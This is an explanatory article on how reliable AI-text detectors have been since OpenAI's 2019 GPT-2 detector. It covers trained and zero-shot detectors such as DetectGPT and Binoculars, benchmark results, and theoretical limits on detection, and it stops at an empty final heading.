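# How reliable AI-text detectors have proved since OpenAI's GPT-2 detector of 2019

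## OpenAI's GPT-2 detector of 2019 and its withdrawn classifier of 2023

An AI-text detector is a program that scores how likely it is that an AI model wrote a given text. Schools run detectors on essays and publishers run them on manuscripts. Interest in them grew quickly after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, but detectors existed before then. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage in fluent English. It released the smaller versions first because it worried about uses such as automated propaganda. With the largest version, in November 2019, it published a detector that recognised GPT-2's text with about 95% accuracy. Much of the later argument about detectors concerns what that figure measured and whether it could hold for other models and other writers.

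Detectors of this kind rest on language models themselves. A language model takes a text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of a word) and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole text of n tokens is the product

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

This probability is tiny for any text of ordinary length, so researchers work with its logarithm, the log probability. To calculate perplexity, they take the average log probability per token, change its sign and exponentiate. If a model gave each token of a text a probability of one in twenty, the text's perplexity would be 20. Pellegrina and Helmy (2025) explain in *AI for scientific integrity* that perplexity measures how hard each word is to predict from the words before it, and that several detectors treat predictable text as a sign that a machine wrote it.

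A zero-shot detector uses such probabilities directly and needs no labelled examples. Both of OpenAI's detectors were trained detectors, which learn from examples labelled as human or AI text.

### How to measure a detector's errors

A detector gives each text a score and flags the text as AI-written if the score is above a chosen threshold. The true positive rate is the share of AI-written texts it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human-written texts it flags. Lowering the threshold increases both, so neither rate means much without the other.

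To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often use the AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random AI text above a random human text. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. A detector with a high AUROC can still miss a lot of AI text when the threshold is strict enough that it flags almost no human text.

Accuracy, the share of all texts that a detector labels correctly, does not distinguish between the two errors. It also depends on the mix of human and AI texts in the test. Outside a test, that mix is described by the base rate, the share of the texts being checked that are AI-written. The base rate matters a great deal, but a teacher usually does not know it.

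### The 2019 detector

OpenAI started with RoBERTa, a Facebook language model that learns by filling in missing words from the text on both sides of the gap. It then fine-tuned RoBERTa (trained it further on a narrower task) to distinguish the output of the largest GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), from WebText, the collection of web pages GPT-2 had learned from. The test set held 5,000 WebText samples and 5,000 generated ones, each 510 tokens long, and included no student essays. The 95% figure therefore applies to long passages, split equally between one known model and one kind of human source.

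The technical report on the release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), also gives results for two simpler methods. The first was a classifier based on weighted counts of words and word pairs. On text sampled at temperature 1, where the model draws each token from its unmodified probabilities, the classifier was right 88% of the time for the smallest GPT-2 and 74% for the largest. On text from top-k sampling, where the model may choose only among the k likeliest tokens (here 40), the classifier was right 93% to 97% of the time. The second method used no training and put a threshold on the total probability that GPT-2 assigned to a text. It reached 83% to 85% on top-k text. The fine-tuned RoBERTa was therefore an advance mainly on the harder material, the temperature-1 text of the largest model.

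The report's own results show that a detector could fail on text sampled differently from its training text. Solaiman and colleagues trained detectors on text from each of three common sampling methods and tested them on text from the others. The methods were temperature 1, top-k, and nucleus or top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen share p. A detector trained on the large model's top-k output scored about 50% on temperature-1 text, no better than chance. One trained on nucleus output scored between roughly 94% and 97% on text from all three methods.

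Ippolito and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, found the same thing independently that November. Their top-k detector's accuracy fell to 42.5% on other sampling methods, and again only the detector trained on nucleus text transferred without much loss. They also give a likely reason. Top-k text puts up to 80% of its weight on the 500 most common tokens, far more than people do, and a detector can do very well by learning that surplus. Theirs passed 80% accuracy on excerpts of 16 tokens. Temperature-1 text has no such surplus, so a detector that looks for it will tend to call everything human, which gives 50% accuracy on a balanced test.

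OpenAI knew about the problem and trained the version it published on a mixture of temperature-1 and nucleus samples. In the notes that came with the code, *GPT-2 Output Detector*, OpenAI wrote that this "should generalize well" to other sampling methods. That was a reasonable expectation for the methods in the 2019 test, but it covered only text sampled from GPT-2, and other researchers later retested the detector on different models.

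This weakness has since lessened but not disappeared. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) repeated the test with RoBERTa detectors and a wider range of settings. A detector trained on top-k text scored 89% on temperature-1 text, where its 2019 counterpart had done no better than chance. But it scored only 68% when the temperature rose above 1, which makes unlikely words more frequent, and 76% when the generator used a penalty against repeating itself. Training on a mixture of settings raised the average to 94%, but this fell to 72% in a small follow-up experiment, and the paper calls even this detector very brittle.

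### Too low for use on its own

OpenAI acknowledged the limits of detection before it released its detector. In August 2019, three months before the release, it wrote that a deployed system would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99% on a variety of generated texts, and that current methods reached only the low to mid 90s. It added that adversaries could change their sampling or fine-tune the generator, and that fine-tuning lowered accuracy further.

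The bar was so high because even a small error rate produces many false accusations when a detector checks a large volume of text. Suppose the 2019 detector's errors fell evenly on human and machine text, so that it wrongly flagged 5% of human writing. A platform that checked a million human-written posts would wrongly flag 50,000 of them. At 99.9% accuracy the number would be 1,000, and at 99.99% it would be 100.

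When OpenAI announced the detector's release, it said that 95% was "not high enough accuracy for standalone detection". It wanted people to combine the tool with metadata (information about where a text came from, such as the account that posted it), human judgment and public education. The company also acknowledged that releasing the detector would help adversaries evade it. In its experiments, larger models' outputs were harder to classify, and it expected that trend to continue. Solaiman and colleagues added that if models came to write text with the same statistical make-up as human text, methods that look only at the content would be insufficient. In 2019 nobody had shown that models would reach that point.

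In *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019), Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues drew a more confident conclusion from similar numbers. They built Grover, a model that writes a whole news article from details such as a headline and a date, and then adapted it to detect such articles. They trained the detector on 5,000 human and 5,000 generated articles and tested it on 8,000 more. It reached 92% accuracy against the largest Grover's output, while the best detectors built on other models reached 73%. They concluded that the best defence against Grover was Grover itself, and that developers should therefore release strong generators publicly, since keeping them private would leave "little recourse" against attackers.

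"Defending Against Neural Fake News", the paper that introduced Grover, attributes detection to traces left by the sampling method. With untruncated sampling, one odd word choice leads to another because the model learned only from human text and never from its own output. The generated article becomes more and more surprising, with a higher perplexity than human news. Nucleus sampling limits this drift by cutting off the tail of unlikely words, but it leaves a different trace, since human writers occasionally use those words. If each human token has a probability p of falling inside the nucleus, all n tokens of a human text fall inside it with probability pⁿ. For p = 0.96, that is about 1.7% at 100 tokens and less than one in a hundred million at 500, whereas every token of a nucleus-sampled text is inside by construction. According to the paper, Grover is better at spotting this because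 it places the edge of the tail where the generator did.

I think many readers would say the paper's own results justify less optimism about detection in general than the headline figure alone would.

The 92% accuracy depended on training on 5,000 articles from the generator being tested. With only 16 to 256 such articles, accuracy stayed around 50%, though it rose to about 78% when the training set also included articles from a smaller Grover. The smallest Grover detector classified the largest Grover's articles correctly only 71% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that Grover detects well even when the generator is much larger. Zellers and colleagues wanted humans to stay involved because of the danger of flagging real news.

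Solaiman and colleagues also disputed the central lesson. They found that RoBERTa, which is not a generator like GPT-2, detected GPT-2's text better than a fine-tuned GPT-2 of similar size. If that holds generally, defenders need samples of a generator's output more than they need the generator.

### The AI Text Classifier

OpenAI released its second detector, the AI Text Classifier, on 31 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT. It was meant to work on text from many models, including those of other companies, which was a much harder task than recognising text from a single model, as the 2019 detector had to do.

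OpenAI trained the classifier on pairs of human and AI texts on the same topic, according to its announcement, *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023). It collected texts that it believed people had written, partly from the data used to train its language models and partly from answers people had written to users' prompts. It split each text into a prompt and a response, then had various language models respond to the same prompts. Matching the topics keeps a classifier from relying on differences in subject between human and AI texts. For the public web page, OpenAI set the threshold high to keep false positives low.

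On OpenAI's "challenge set" of English texts, the classifier labelled 26% of the AI-written texts "likely AI-written" and wrongly labelled 9% of the human-written texts as AI-written.

The 2019 detector's 95% and the 2023 classifier's 26% measure different things. The 95% is accuracy on a test split evenly between human and AI text, while the 26% is the share of AI-written text that the classifier caught at a deliberately cautious threshold. On an evenly split test, the 2023 error rates would give an accuracy of 58.5%, the average of 26% for AI text and 91% for human text. This is still not a like-for-like comparison, because the texts and the models that wrote them differ. OpenAI said that the new classifier was significantly more reliable than the old one on text from recent AI systems. The fall from 95% therefore reflects a harder test at least in part, but these two results don't show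 how much.

What a teacher could do with the classifier is a separate matter, and here the base rate comes in. Take 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 200, and assume the error rates of the challenge set. The classifier flags 26% of the 200 AI essays, which is 52, and 9% of the 800 human essays, which is 72. Of its 124 flags, 42% are right. Now let AI have written only 100 of the essays. The classifier flags 26 of those and 81 of the 900 human ones, and just 24% of the flags are right. The classifier is the same in both cases. In general, with base rate b, the share of flags that are right is

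b · TPR / (b · TPR + (1 − b) · FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The absence of a flag says little either. In the first example 876 essays pass unflagged and AI wrote 148 of them, or 17%, against the 20% that the teacher could have assumed before running anything.

OpenAI listed the classifier's limits and said that nobody should use it as a primary tool for decisions. It was very unreliable on text below 1,000 characters, performed significantly worse in languages other than English, and was unreliable on computer code. People could edit AI text to evade it. On inputs very unlike its training data, it sometimes gave wrong answers with extremely high confidence. No classifier could tell whether a person or an AI wrote some very predictable text, such as a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers, because the text would be the same either way.

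### An independent test, and the withdrawal

Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Perception, performance, and detectability of conversational artificial intelligence across 32 university courses*, tested the classifier on real coursework. Teachers at New York University Abu Dhabi supplied ten questions per course, with three student answers to each, and in January 2023 the researchers had ChatGPT answer each question three times. After they dropped answers that consisted only of equations, 280 questions remained. The classifier missed 49% of the ChatGPT answers and wrongly flagged 5% of the student answers. GPTZero, another detector, missed 32% of the ChatGPT answers but wrongly flagged 18% of the student answers.

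Ibrahim and colleagues' 51% detection rate is about twice OpenAI's 26%, partly because they counted differently. The classifier sorted texts into five grades, from "very unlikely" to "likely" AI-generated. Ibrahim and colleagues counted both "possibly" and "likely" as flags, while OpenAI's 26% covers only "likely". A looser criterion on the same texts should also have produced more false positives, but the false-positive rate on the students' writing was lower than OpenAI's 9%. The texts must therefore also have been easier to separate. The AI texts were unedited answers from a single chatbot, and OpenAI had described its own test set as a challenge.

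With these more favorable rates, a larger share of flags would also be correct, though hardly enough to justify an accusation. If AI wrote 200 of 1,000 essays, 72% of the flags would be correct, falling to 53% if it wrote 100.

The advantage disappeared when Ibrahim and colleagues ran the ChatGPT answers through Quillbot, a paraphrasing tool popular with students, with its synonym setting at the maximum. The share that the classifier missed rose from 49% to 98%. The test somewhat favoured evasion, because they tried every Quillbot mode and counted a success if any version went undetected. But a student with access to a detector could do the same.

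OpenAI withdrew the classifier on 20 July 2023, less than six months after launch. In a notice added to the original announcement, it attributed the withdrawal to the tool's "low rate of accuracy" and cited no new measurements. OpenAI had released the classifier partly to find out whether such imperfect tools were useful, and had published the poor figures from the start. OpenAI had not released a new version as of September 2025, according to Pellegrina and Helmy.

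OpenAI has since turned to marking content when its models produce it. It started with images and audio, then added text in the European Union, according to its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (October 2026). Researchers are the first to get access to the text detector. The text mark is a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. In *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, Rijo (2026) reports that the detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1%, but only 17% after a quarter of the words are changed.

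## DetectGPT and detection from a model's own probabilities

A trained detector, such as either of OpenAI's, tends to overfit to the topics in its training examples and needs retraining for each new model it should detect. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023) proposed a zero-shot detector, DetectGPT, that avoids both problems, at least in principle, because it relies on the probabilities the suspected model assigns to the text.

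Solaiman and colleagues had already tried the simplest version of this in 2019, when they put a threshold on a text's log probability. But plain human prose can be quite predictable too. Mitchell and colleagues instead measured how the log probability changes when the wording changes slightly. They hypothesized that a model's own text sits near a local peak of its log probability, so small rewrites mostly lower it. People choose words for reasons that have little to do with the model, so rewriting human text may raise or lower the log probability.

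### How DetectGPT scores a text

DetectGPT first hides random two-word spans until it has masked about 15% of the words. T5, a Google model that fills gaps in text, then supplies new words for the gaps. DetectGPT repeats this up to 100 times, starting from the original each time, and the suspected source model calculates the log probability of the original and of every rewrite. With x for the original, x̃₁ to x̃ₖ for the k rewrites and σ for the standard deviation of the rewrites' log probabilities, the score is

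score(x) = [log p(x) − (1/k) · Σ log p(x̃ᵢ)] / σ

DetectGPT flags the text if the score is above the threshold. Dividing by σ typically added about 0.02 to the AUROC.

In an invented example, an AI text has a log probability of −210, and its rewrites average −226 with a standard deviation of 8. The difference of 16 is two standard deviations, so the text scores 2.0. A human text has a log probability of −260 and its rewrites average −262, with the same standard deviation, so it scores 0.25. A threshold on log probability alone would also separate these two texts. But it would wrongly flag a very plain human text of the same length with a log probability of −205, because that text is more predictable than the AI text. If its rewrites average −207, with the same standard deviation, it scores only 0.25.

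The score measures curvature, meaning how sharply a function bends around a point. For a function f of one variable and a small step h,

f(x) − ½ · [f(x + h) + f(x − h)] ≈ −½ · h² · f″(x)

On a straight slope, the step up and the step down cancel, so the left side is zero. At a peak, both steps lead down, and a sharper peak makes the left side larger. With many variables, averaging over random steps estimates the total curvature in all directions (the negative of the Hessian matrix's trace).

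Words don't vary continuously, so for text this is an interpretation. Mitchell and colleagues treat a passage as a point in a space of meanings and T5's rewrites as small random steps in that space. The steps have to lead to natural text, since random words would lower the probability of any passage, whether a person or a model wrote it. The experiments fit this account, because filling the gaps with random words worked poorly and larger versions of T5 gave better detection.

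### Results

For the main test, Mitchell and colleagues had five models, ranging from GPT-2 to the open 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, continue the first 30 tokens of human texts at temperature 1. The texts were news articles, Wikipedia paragraphs and stories. DetectGPT had the highest AUROC of the zero-shot methods in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and text type.

DetectGPT scored 0.95 on news articles generated by GPT-NeoX, against 0.81 for the best earlier zero-shot method. On Wikipedia-style text from the same model, it scored 0.79, against 0.76 for the best earlier method. It had scored 0.99 on the same kind of text from GPT-2, so at least here it did considerably worse on the larger model.

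The comparison with both sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2 detector used text from GPT-3 and Jurassic-2, two commercial models with about 175 billion parameters each. DetectGPT averaged 0.83, the larger GPT-2 detector 0.82 and the smaller one 0.77. With 150 examples per dataset, a lead of 0.01 means little. Results also differed clearly by subject. On GPT-3's news articles, the larger GPT-2 detector beat DetectGPT by 0.92 to 0.84, which is impressive for a detector trained on the output of a much smaller model. On GPT-3's answers to medical questions, it fell to 0.71, while DetectGPT again scored 0.84.

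In a separate test on German news, the GPT-2 detectors failed altogether, unsurprisingly, since OpenAI had trained them on mostly English web pages. DetectGPT, using a multilingual version of T5 for the rewrites, did about as well in German as in English. The results therefore support the case against trained detectors, but mainly for text very different from their training data.

### What DetectGPT requires

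DetectGPT needs the log probabilities that the source model assigns to the text. OpenAI's interface for GPT-3 returned them, but ChatGPT's did not, and ChatGPT was the model most teachers worried about. Someone checking an essay also usually doesn't know which model to suspect.

Another model can do the scoring, but detection then gets worse. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) measured the loss in *Fast-DetectGPT*, using GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, as the scorer. DetectGPT's average AUROC on text from five open models fell from 0.96 to 0.87. Its AUROC was 0.82 on ChatGPT's text and 0.62 on GPT-4's. A plain threshold on GPT-Neo's log probability did better on both, with 0.94 and 0.82, so DetectGPT's rewriting step made detection worse in this setting.

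The rewriting also takes a lot of computation, because T5 must produce 100 versions of each passage and the scoring model must process them all. Bao and colleagues needed about 22 hours on one graphics processor to run DetectGPT on the news texts for five models. Later tests showed that paraphrasing also weakens DetectGPT.

Another problem is that a detector can have a high AUROC, the measure behind all these results, and still miss most AI text when few false positives are allowed. A detector that scored 5% of human texts above every AI text and the other 95% below every AI text would have an AUROC of 0.95, the same as DetectGPT's on GPT-NeoX news. But any threshold strict enough to flag fewer than 5% of human texts would catch no AI text. Real score distributions are rarely this extreme, but a school that can tolerate flagging one human text in a hundred needs to know the true positive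 rate at that threshold.

### Fast-DetectGPT, Binoculars and Glimpse

Fast-DetectGPT removes the rewriting step. In DetectGPT, each changed word alters the context of all the words after it, so the scoring model has to go through every rewrite from the start. Bao and colleagues keep the original text fixed. At each position they compare the actual token with the other tokens that could have followed the same preceding words. A language model gives probabilities for all of these in a single pass, so no rewrites are necessary. The score is

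score(x) = [log p(x) − μ] / σ, with μ = Σⱼ Σₜ q(t | x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁) · log p(t | x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁)

Here j runs over the positions in the text and t over the vocabulary. The model q proposes the alternatives and p scores them, though one model can do both. μ is the expected log probability if q had picked each token, and σ is the corresponding standard deviation. The score measures how much more predictable the actual words are than the alternatives. In Bao and colleagues' tests, it was typically around 3 for machine text and close to 0 for human text.

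Fast-DetectGPT was about 340 times faster than DetectGPT and more accurate. With stand-in models, its AUROC was 0.96 on ChatGPT's text and 0.91 on GPT-4's. It caught 87% of ChatGPT's stories at a false positive rate of 1%. In the same experiments, the larger GPT-2 detector's AUROC fell from 0.84 on GPT-3's text to 0.69 on ChatGPT's and 0.56 on GPT-4's, which is little better than guessing.

But on news written by Llama 2, an open model from Meta, Fast-DetectGPT with the same stand-ins reached only 0.70. Bao and colleagues suspected that the scoring model's training text differed too much from the source model's.

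Binoculars, which *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024) introduced, deals with a different weakness. A detector sees a text without the prompt that produced it, and a strange prompt leads to text that looks surprising. The standard example, as *DACTYL* (2025) recounts, is a request for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. A chatbot's answer will have a high perplexity, and a detector that relies on perplexity will take it for human writing. Binoculars corrects for this by dividing by a second quantity, the cross-perplexity. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) writes the score as

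B(s) = log PPL₁(s) / log X-PPL₁,₂(s)

The numerator is the log perplexity of the text s under the first model. The denominator is the average cross-entropy between the two models' predictions along the text, which is roughly how unlikely one model's predicted words are under the other. An unusual subject raises both, so the ratio changes less than the perplexity does. A low ratio is treated as a sign that AI wrote the text. The usual pair is Falcon-7B and its chat version, Falcon-7B-Instruct.

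Binoculars is more similar to Fast-DetectGPT than it looks. When Fast-DetectGPT uses two models, −μ is also a cross-entropy between their predictions, summed over the text. Both methods compare how surprising the words are with how surprising a model's choices would have been, but Fast-DetectGPT takes the difference and Binoculars takes the ratio. *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods* (2026) gives Binoculars' headline figures as an accuracy above 90% with a false positive rate of 0.01%.

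Both detectors still relied on small open models to score text. In *Glimpse*, Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found a way to use large commercial models. Some companies' interfaces return the probability of each token in a submitted text, along with the few most likely tokens at that position. Glimpse estimates the rest of the distribution by assuming that probabilities decline in a regular pattern from the most likely token down and add up to 1. Fast-DetectGPT can then use the estimated distribution.

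With GPT-3.5 as the scorer, the average AUROC over five commercial models rose from 0.91 to 0.95. The gain was largest on Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 0.81 to 0.92. Newer scorers were not always better, since Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, both more recent than GPT-Neo, averaged 0.79 and 0.75. Glimpse also cannot use a model whose interface does not provide the probabilities of submitted text, a limitation that also prevented DetectGPT from using ChatGPT.

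### The RAID benchmark of 2024

Until 2024, most detectors had been tested only on datasets built by their own developers. In *RAID*, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) built a shared test set with more than 6 million AI texts from 11 models. It covers eight kinds of writing, including news, paper abstracts, poetry and recipes, and four ways of choosing tokens. It also includes 11 attacks, such as misspellings and swapped synonyms. They ran 12 detectors on it, setting each one's threshold separately for every kind of writing so that it wrongly flagged 5% of the human texts.

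The table gives the true positive rates on text without attacks. The last column shows how many human texts each detector flagged at a threshold of 0.5, a common default.

| Detector | All 11 models | GPT-2 text | GPT-4 text | Human texts flagged at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 detector, smaller | 59.1% | 84.0% | 42.4% | 6.59% |
| GPT-2 detector, larger | 56.7% | 96.3% | 33.8% | 2.91% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 73.6% | 72.1% | 73.9% | 23.2% |
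| Binoculars | 79.6% | 68.9% | 91.9% | 0.00% |

Five years later, the larger GPT-2 detector was still excellent at detecting GPT-2's text, but it missed two thirds of GPT-4's. The zero-shot detectors generalized to new models much better, as Mitchell and colleagues had hoped. One commercial detector, Originality, scored higher than all of them, at 85.0%.

The zeros for Binoculars need careful reading because its scores are on a different scale. It needed a threshold below 0.1 to reach a false positive rate of 5%, so 0.5 is extremely strict for it. Fast-DetectGPT needed a threshold of around 0.9 to reach the same rate, and anyone who left it at 0.5 would have flagged almost a quarter of the human texts. Detectors therefore need to be calibrated on human writing of the relevant kind before use.

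The averages also hide some total or near-total failures. Binoculars caught all of GPT-4's news articles when the model always took the most likely token, but only 0.1% of those from Mistral, a small open model, when that model sampled at random with a penalty on repeated words. Fast-DetectGPT dropped from 100% to zero in a similar comparison. These failures make sense because the detectors look for a preference for likely tokens, and a repetition penalty pushes the model away from tokens it would otherwise favour.

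### Zero-shot detectors in 2026

Trained detectors have since overtaken probability-based ones in direct comparisons. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ranked seven detectors by accuracy at fixed thresholds on human text and text from eight fairly small open chat models. Pangram, a commercial trained detector, came first with 98.2%, and GPTZero was second with 90.9%. Fast-DetectGPT reached 87.5% and Binoculars 81.5%, the reverse of their order in RAID.

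AI-edited text is much harder to detect. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested detectors on scientific abstracts that 23 versions of language models had rewritten, with thresholds set for a false positive rate of 1%. The median true positive rate was 4.3% for Fast-DetectGPT, 2.5% for Binoculars and 0.1% for OpenAI's 2019 detector. Flagging 1% of abstracts at random would have caught 1% of the rewrites. Binoculars caught fewer rewrites than Fast-DetectGPT despite a slightly higher median AUROC (0.67 against 0.65), because a detector with a higher AUROC can still perform worse at low false positive rates.

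Results still vary widely with the test set and the scoring model. *DetectZoo* (2026) reports a mean AUROC of 0.67 for Fast-DetectGPT on one set of AI news articles and 0.96 on another, though both sets draw on the same collection of human articles. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tried Binoculars with Qwen2.5 models for a survey of AI text on the web, but returned to the older Falcon pair after getting an AUROC of 0.702 on English. Researchers are still looking for better signals. One 2026 method, tested in *SPADE* (2026), scores a text at a high and a low temperature and uses the difference.

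The problem that DetectGPT set out to solve also remains. In *SnapJudge* (2026), a test on mathematical scientific writing, Pangram 4 labelled at most a quarter of the passages from the new models GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 as AI or mixed. The paper's own trained detectors also did worse on these models, but improved clearly after retraining with 1,150 passages from them.

A newer approach is to ask a strong chatbot whether AI wrote a text, which requires neither retraining nor access to probabilities. According to *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), the best closed models now match trained detectors at this task, with false positive rates near zero on 9,687 human-written English documents.

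## Sadasivan et al. on the limits of reliable detection

Retraining can often fix a detector that fails on a new model, but it would not help if AI text were statistically identical to human text, a possibility OpenAI raised in 2019. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) formalised this concern by proving an upper limit on the AUROC of any detector. They predicted that this limit would fall as language models improved. The proof is short and sound, but the prediction rests on a further assumption about language models. Test results from 2026 count against the prediction, at least for fairly long texts from chatbots.

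### Total variation distance and the ceiling

The theorem treats human writing and AI writing as two probability distributions over all possible texts. The total variation distance (TV) between them is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one set of texts. With M for the AI distribution, H for the human one and E for a set of texts,

TV = max over E of |M(E) − H(E)|

TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no text can come from both.

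Suppose only four texts existed. People write them with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a model writes them with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The third and fourth texts together make up 70% of the model's output and 30% of people's. No other set of texts has a larger gap, so the total variation distance (TV) is 0.4. A detector that flags these two texts has a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 30%, and no detector can achieve a larger difference between the two rates.

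The general proof works the same way. At any threshold, a detector flags some set of texts. Its true positive rate is the AI probability of that set and its false positive rate is the human probability, so

true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

The AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, inside a square with sides of length 1. The inequality keeps the curve out of a triangle in the top left corner, whose two equal sides have length 1 − TV. Subtracting that triangle from the square gives the theorem:

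AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = ½ + TV − TV²/2

Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, gives the matching result for errors. If human and AI texts are equally common, the lowest possible average error is (1 − TV)/2.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest true positive rate at 1% false positives | Lowest average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.680 | 21% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% | 5% |

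A school can catch 90% of AI essays while flagging only 1% of human ones only if the total variation distance between the distributions of AI and human text is at least 0.90 − 0.01 = 0.89. The two distributions must therefore be almost entirely separate before detection is reliable enough to support accusations.

Even the best detector may stay below the AUROC ceiling. In the four-text example, the ceiling is 0.82 and the best detector reaches 0.75. Sadasivan and colleagues showed that for any distribution of human text, there is some distribution of AI text for which a detector reaches the ceiling exactly, so the formula couldn't give a lower ceiling and still hold in every case.

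### Do better models have a smaller TV?

The theorem holds for any two distributions, so to predict that detection will get harder, Sadasivan and colleagues also had to assume that more advanced models produce text closer to human text. They found this assumption intuitive but acknowledged that it is extremely difficult to check, because nobody can list the probabilities of all possible texts. They offered two experiments in support of the assumption.

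For the first experiment, Sadasivan et al. invented a language in which every text is three tokens long and a random table sets the probability of each next token. They trained small neural networks of various sizes on 20,000 such texts. In this language they could calculate the total variation distance (TV) exactly, and it fell as the networks got larger.

In the second experiment, Sadasivan and colleagues compared WebText with the output of the four sizes of GPT-2. They divided the vocabulary into five groups and replaced each token with the label of its group, so that a three-token sequence had only 125 possible forms. The estimated total variation distance fell as model size increased, at every sequence length tested.

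This is weak evidence about chatbots. Merging tokens into groups discards information, so it can lower TV but never raise it. If a model greatly overused one word and underused another in the same group, the simplified texts might show no difference. Also, the toy networks and GPT-2 were trained only to reproduce the text they learned from, while chatbot developers go on to train their models for other goals.

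The gap between a detector's true and false positive rates only gives a lower limit for TV, so its lower scores on newer models do not show that TV has fallen either. In the RAID benchmark of 2024, OpenAI's larger GPT-2 detector caught 34% of GPT-4's text at a false positive rate of 5%. That result alone gives a lower limit of 0.29, but Binoculars caught 92% of the same text, which raises the limit to 0.87.

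### Paraphrased text

Sadasivan and colleagues also measured how well existing detectors identify paraphrased AI text. On passages from a mid-sized GPT-2, paraphrasing reduced DetectGPT's AUROC from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above guessing. Paraphrasing affected OpenAI's larger GPT-2 detector less. At a false positive rate of 1%, its true positive rate fell from 100% to about 92%, and to 80% when the attacker could query the detector repeatedly.

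The paper's introduction gives lower figures, 25.2% for DetectGPT and 60% for the GPT-2 detector, for what appears to be the same comparison. An AUROC of 25.2% would mean that DetectGPT usually rated the paraphrased AI text as more human than the human text.

Text from Llama 2 was harder for the 2019 detector to catch. It caught 65% before paraphrasing and between 50% and 60% afterwards. Sadasivan and colleagues suspect that trained detectors resisted paraphrasing better than zero-shot ones partly because their training data included human texts used in the test, which would inflate their results.

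These experiments show that particular detectors are fragile, but not that paraphrasing lowered TV. A paraphrase may evade a detector because it is closer to human writing, or only because it is unlike the text the detector was trained to recognise. In the second case, a better detector could still catch it.

### What more text can do

The ceiling applies to one text at a time. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a detector can often use several texts from the same source, such as all the posts from a social media account.

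Their proof relies on counting. Suppose 60% of a model's texts fall into some set and only 40% of human texts do, so that TV is 0.2. A single text is weak evidence. But among 100 independent texts, about 60 will fall into the set if the model wrote them and about 40 if people did, so a detector can flag the account when the count exceeds 50. For n texts, the probability of a mistake in either direction is at most exp(−n·TV²/2). The TV between whole collections of n texts is therefore at least

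1 − 2·exp(−n·TV²/2)

If TV is 0.2 for single texts, the formula gives 0.73 for n = 100 and 0.995 for n = 300. At 300 texts, the counting detector would wrongly flag at most 0.25% of human accounts and miss at most 0.25% of AI accounts. With fewer than 35 texts, the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. The number of texts needed is proportional to 1/TV², so halving TV quadruples it.

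The four-text example shows that the best detector doesn't always reach the AUROC ceiling, although Chakraborty and colleagues assume it does. Their conclusion still holds, because the best detector's AUROC is always at least ½ + TV/2, which also approaches 1 as TV does.

Their experiments also suggest that detection improves with more text. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 73% to 97% when it judged two texts from the same source instead of one. OpenAI's GPT-2 detectors improved from around 50% to around 90% on longer passages, including passages from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Paraphrasing lowered the larger detector's performance by about 15%, but longer passages still helped.

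The argument's weak point is its assumption of independence. Sadasivan and colleagues replied that the sentences of a document are usually correlated, that a teacher can hardly ask a student to write several essays for one assignment, and that a person may edit a bot's posts. Chakraborty and colleagues have a second theorem for dependent sentences, in which a number ρ measures how strongly each sentence follows the average of the earlier ones. But if all 300 sentences belong to one connected passage and ρ is just 0.05, the guaranteed TV drops from 0.995 to about 0.12, which is less than the 0.2 a single sentence already provides, so the bound is useless in this case.

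Several essays by one student share that student's habits, so they are not a random sample of human writing. If the student's usual style resembles the model's, the tenth essay will probably resemble it too, and the detector will wrongly flag the student again, with more confidence.

Schnell observes that the two theorems are compatible. Sadasivan and colleagues describe what happens when the distributions move closer together, and Chakraborty and colleagues describe how much evidence can make up for it.

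Kirchenbauer and colleagues raised a more technical objection in 2023. A computer draws tokens with a pseudorandom generator, which always produces the same text from the same starting number, or seed. A person is extremely unlikely to write any of those exact texts, so the true TV is close to 1 and the theorem's ceiling hardly limits detectors. Sadasivan and colleagues answered that no detector could exploit this in a feasible amount of time without knowing the seed. They proved a version of the theorem for detectors that run in feasible time, and it differs from the original only by a negligible correction.

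### The forecast and the tests of 2026

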